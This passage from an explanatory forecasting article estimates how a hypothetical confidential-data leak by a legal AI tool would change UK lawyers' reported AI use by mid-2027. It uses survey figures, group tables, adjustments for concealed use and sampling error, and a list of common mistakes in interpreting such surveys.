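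The large scandal in this example is therefore a different kind of failure, a data leak. A widely used legal AI tool exposes many clients' confidential documents, and BBC News and at least two national newspapers report it in the three months before the survey. In mid-2026, 53% of lawyers worried about leaks of confidential data, compared with 83% who worried about false information, so they would learn more from news of a leak. The definition leaves out how law firms respond, because counting a scandal as large only when firms suspended their tools would build part of the predicted effect into the forecast.

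#### Splitting the forecast by group

A leak would probably affect large organizations most, at least at first. According to LexisNexis, 57% of respondents at large firms said AI was embedded in their organization's strategy and operations, compared with 13% at small firms and 3% at the Bar. One decision at a large firm could take a tool away from hundreds of lawyers. But lawyers at large firms are the most likely to say they depend on AI to do their jobs (15%, compared with 6% of barristers), so managers would be under pressure to restore the tool or replace it.

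The next table combines LexisNexis's groups into three. The shares of respondents are assumptions that reproduce the 74% total, and both forecasts are the author's.

| Group | Assumed share of respondents | Weekly use, mid-2026 | Mid-2027, no large scandal | Mid-2027, after a large scandal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house teams, large and mid-sized firms | 56% | 82% | 88% | 83% |
| Small firms and the public sector | 30% | 68% | 77% | 75% |
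| Barristers and academics | 14% | 55% | 66% | 64% |
| All | 100% | 74% | 82% | 78% |

The scandal lowers weekly use by four points from the baseline, though weekly use still rises from 74% to 78%.

#### Correcting for hidden use

Some of those four points would reflect lawyers who still used AI but had stopped admitting it. In a Clio survey of the UK and Ireland, reported in the Law Gazette, 89% of legal professionals used AI but only 7% of clients recalled their lawyer saying so. Clients may forget, or their own cases may not have involved AI, but lawyers clearly don't advertise it. They have less reason to hide it from a pollster than from a client. The author assumes that after a leak, one in 40 weekly users would stop reporting their use. Actual weekly use would then be 80%, and about half of the apparent effect would come from concealment.

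#### The forecast

The ranges below are meant to contain the result four times out of five. The daily figures use the same assumptions about growth and the effect of a scandal.

| Reported use | Mid-2026 | Mid-2027, no large scandal | Mid-2027, after a large scandal |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least weekly | 74% | 82% (75–88%) | 78% (68–86%) |
| Daily | 34% | 45% (36–55%) | 39% (28–51%) |

The forecast depends more on the choice of growth trend than on the leak. Using the American growth rate instead of the British one raises the forecast for weekly use by seven points, while the leak lowers it by four. A 10% chance of such a leak in those three months, which is also an assumption, would lower the overall forecast by less than half a point.

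#### Results that would change the view

With about 543 people in each survey, chance alone could move the difference between them by about five points either way, so the survey can't confirm a four-point effect, though it could detect a much larger one. A result of 82% after a leak would not prove that the leak had no effect. If weekly use fell below 68% after a large scandal, with the same question and a similar mix of respondents, the author would abandon the view that failures mostly slow the growth of professional AI use. A fall in daily use as well would strengthen the case against that view.

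A result below 70% without a large scandal would cast doubt on the trend. Forecasters would first need to check the survey's wording and mix of respondents, then whether lawyers had grown disappointed with the tools for reasons unrelated to the news.

Changes within groups need more caution. If LexisNexis surveyed 100 lawyers at large firms each time, chance alone could make their weekly use appear to change by 11 points. A fall from 78% to 60% at large firms alongside a rise at small ones would be hard to explain by chance. It would be the best evidence yet that a scandal can change who uses AI without changing the total much.

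### Common mistakes

- Treating worry as withdrawal. In August 2025, 81% of barristers were concerned about relying on inaccurate information, after seven months in which the share using AI had risen by half.
- Counting cases without users. A doubling of Lee's tally by mid-2027 would not show that lawyers had become more careless. Charlotin warns that his own database covers neither all fake citations nor all use of AI in court filings.
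- Comparing different surveys. Digitalisation World's *UK law firms report higher AI usage and operational gains* describes a 2026 survey in which 62% of UK legal professionals used AI regularly. Someone who set that beside LexisNexis's 74% could report a 12-point fall that never happened. The two surveys nearly agree on daily use, at 31% and 34%, although the 31% also includes people who call AI a core part of their work.
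- Reading a move between products as a fall in use. In LexisNexis's winter survey, 28% of lawyers used only legal AI tools for research, 17% used only general ones and about 20% used both. If a scandal drove everyone in the 17% to a legal tool, the share using general chatbots for research would drop from 37% to 20%, while the share using AI for research stayed at 65%.
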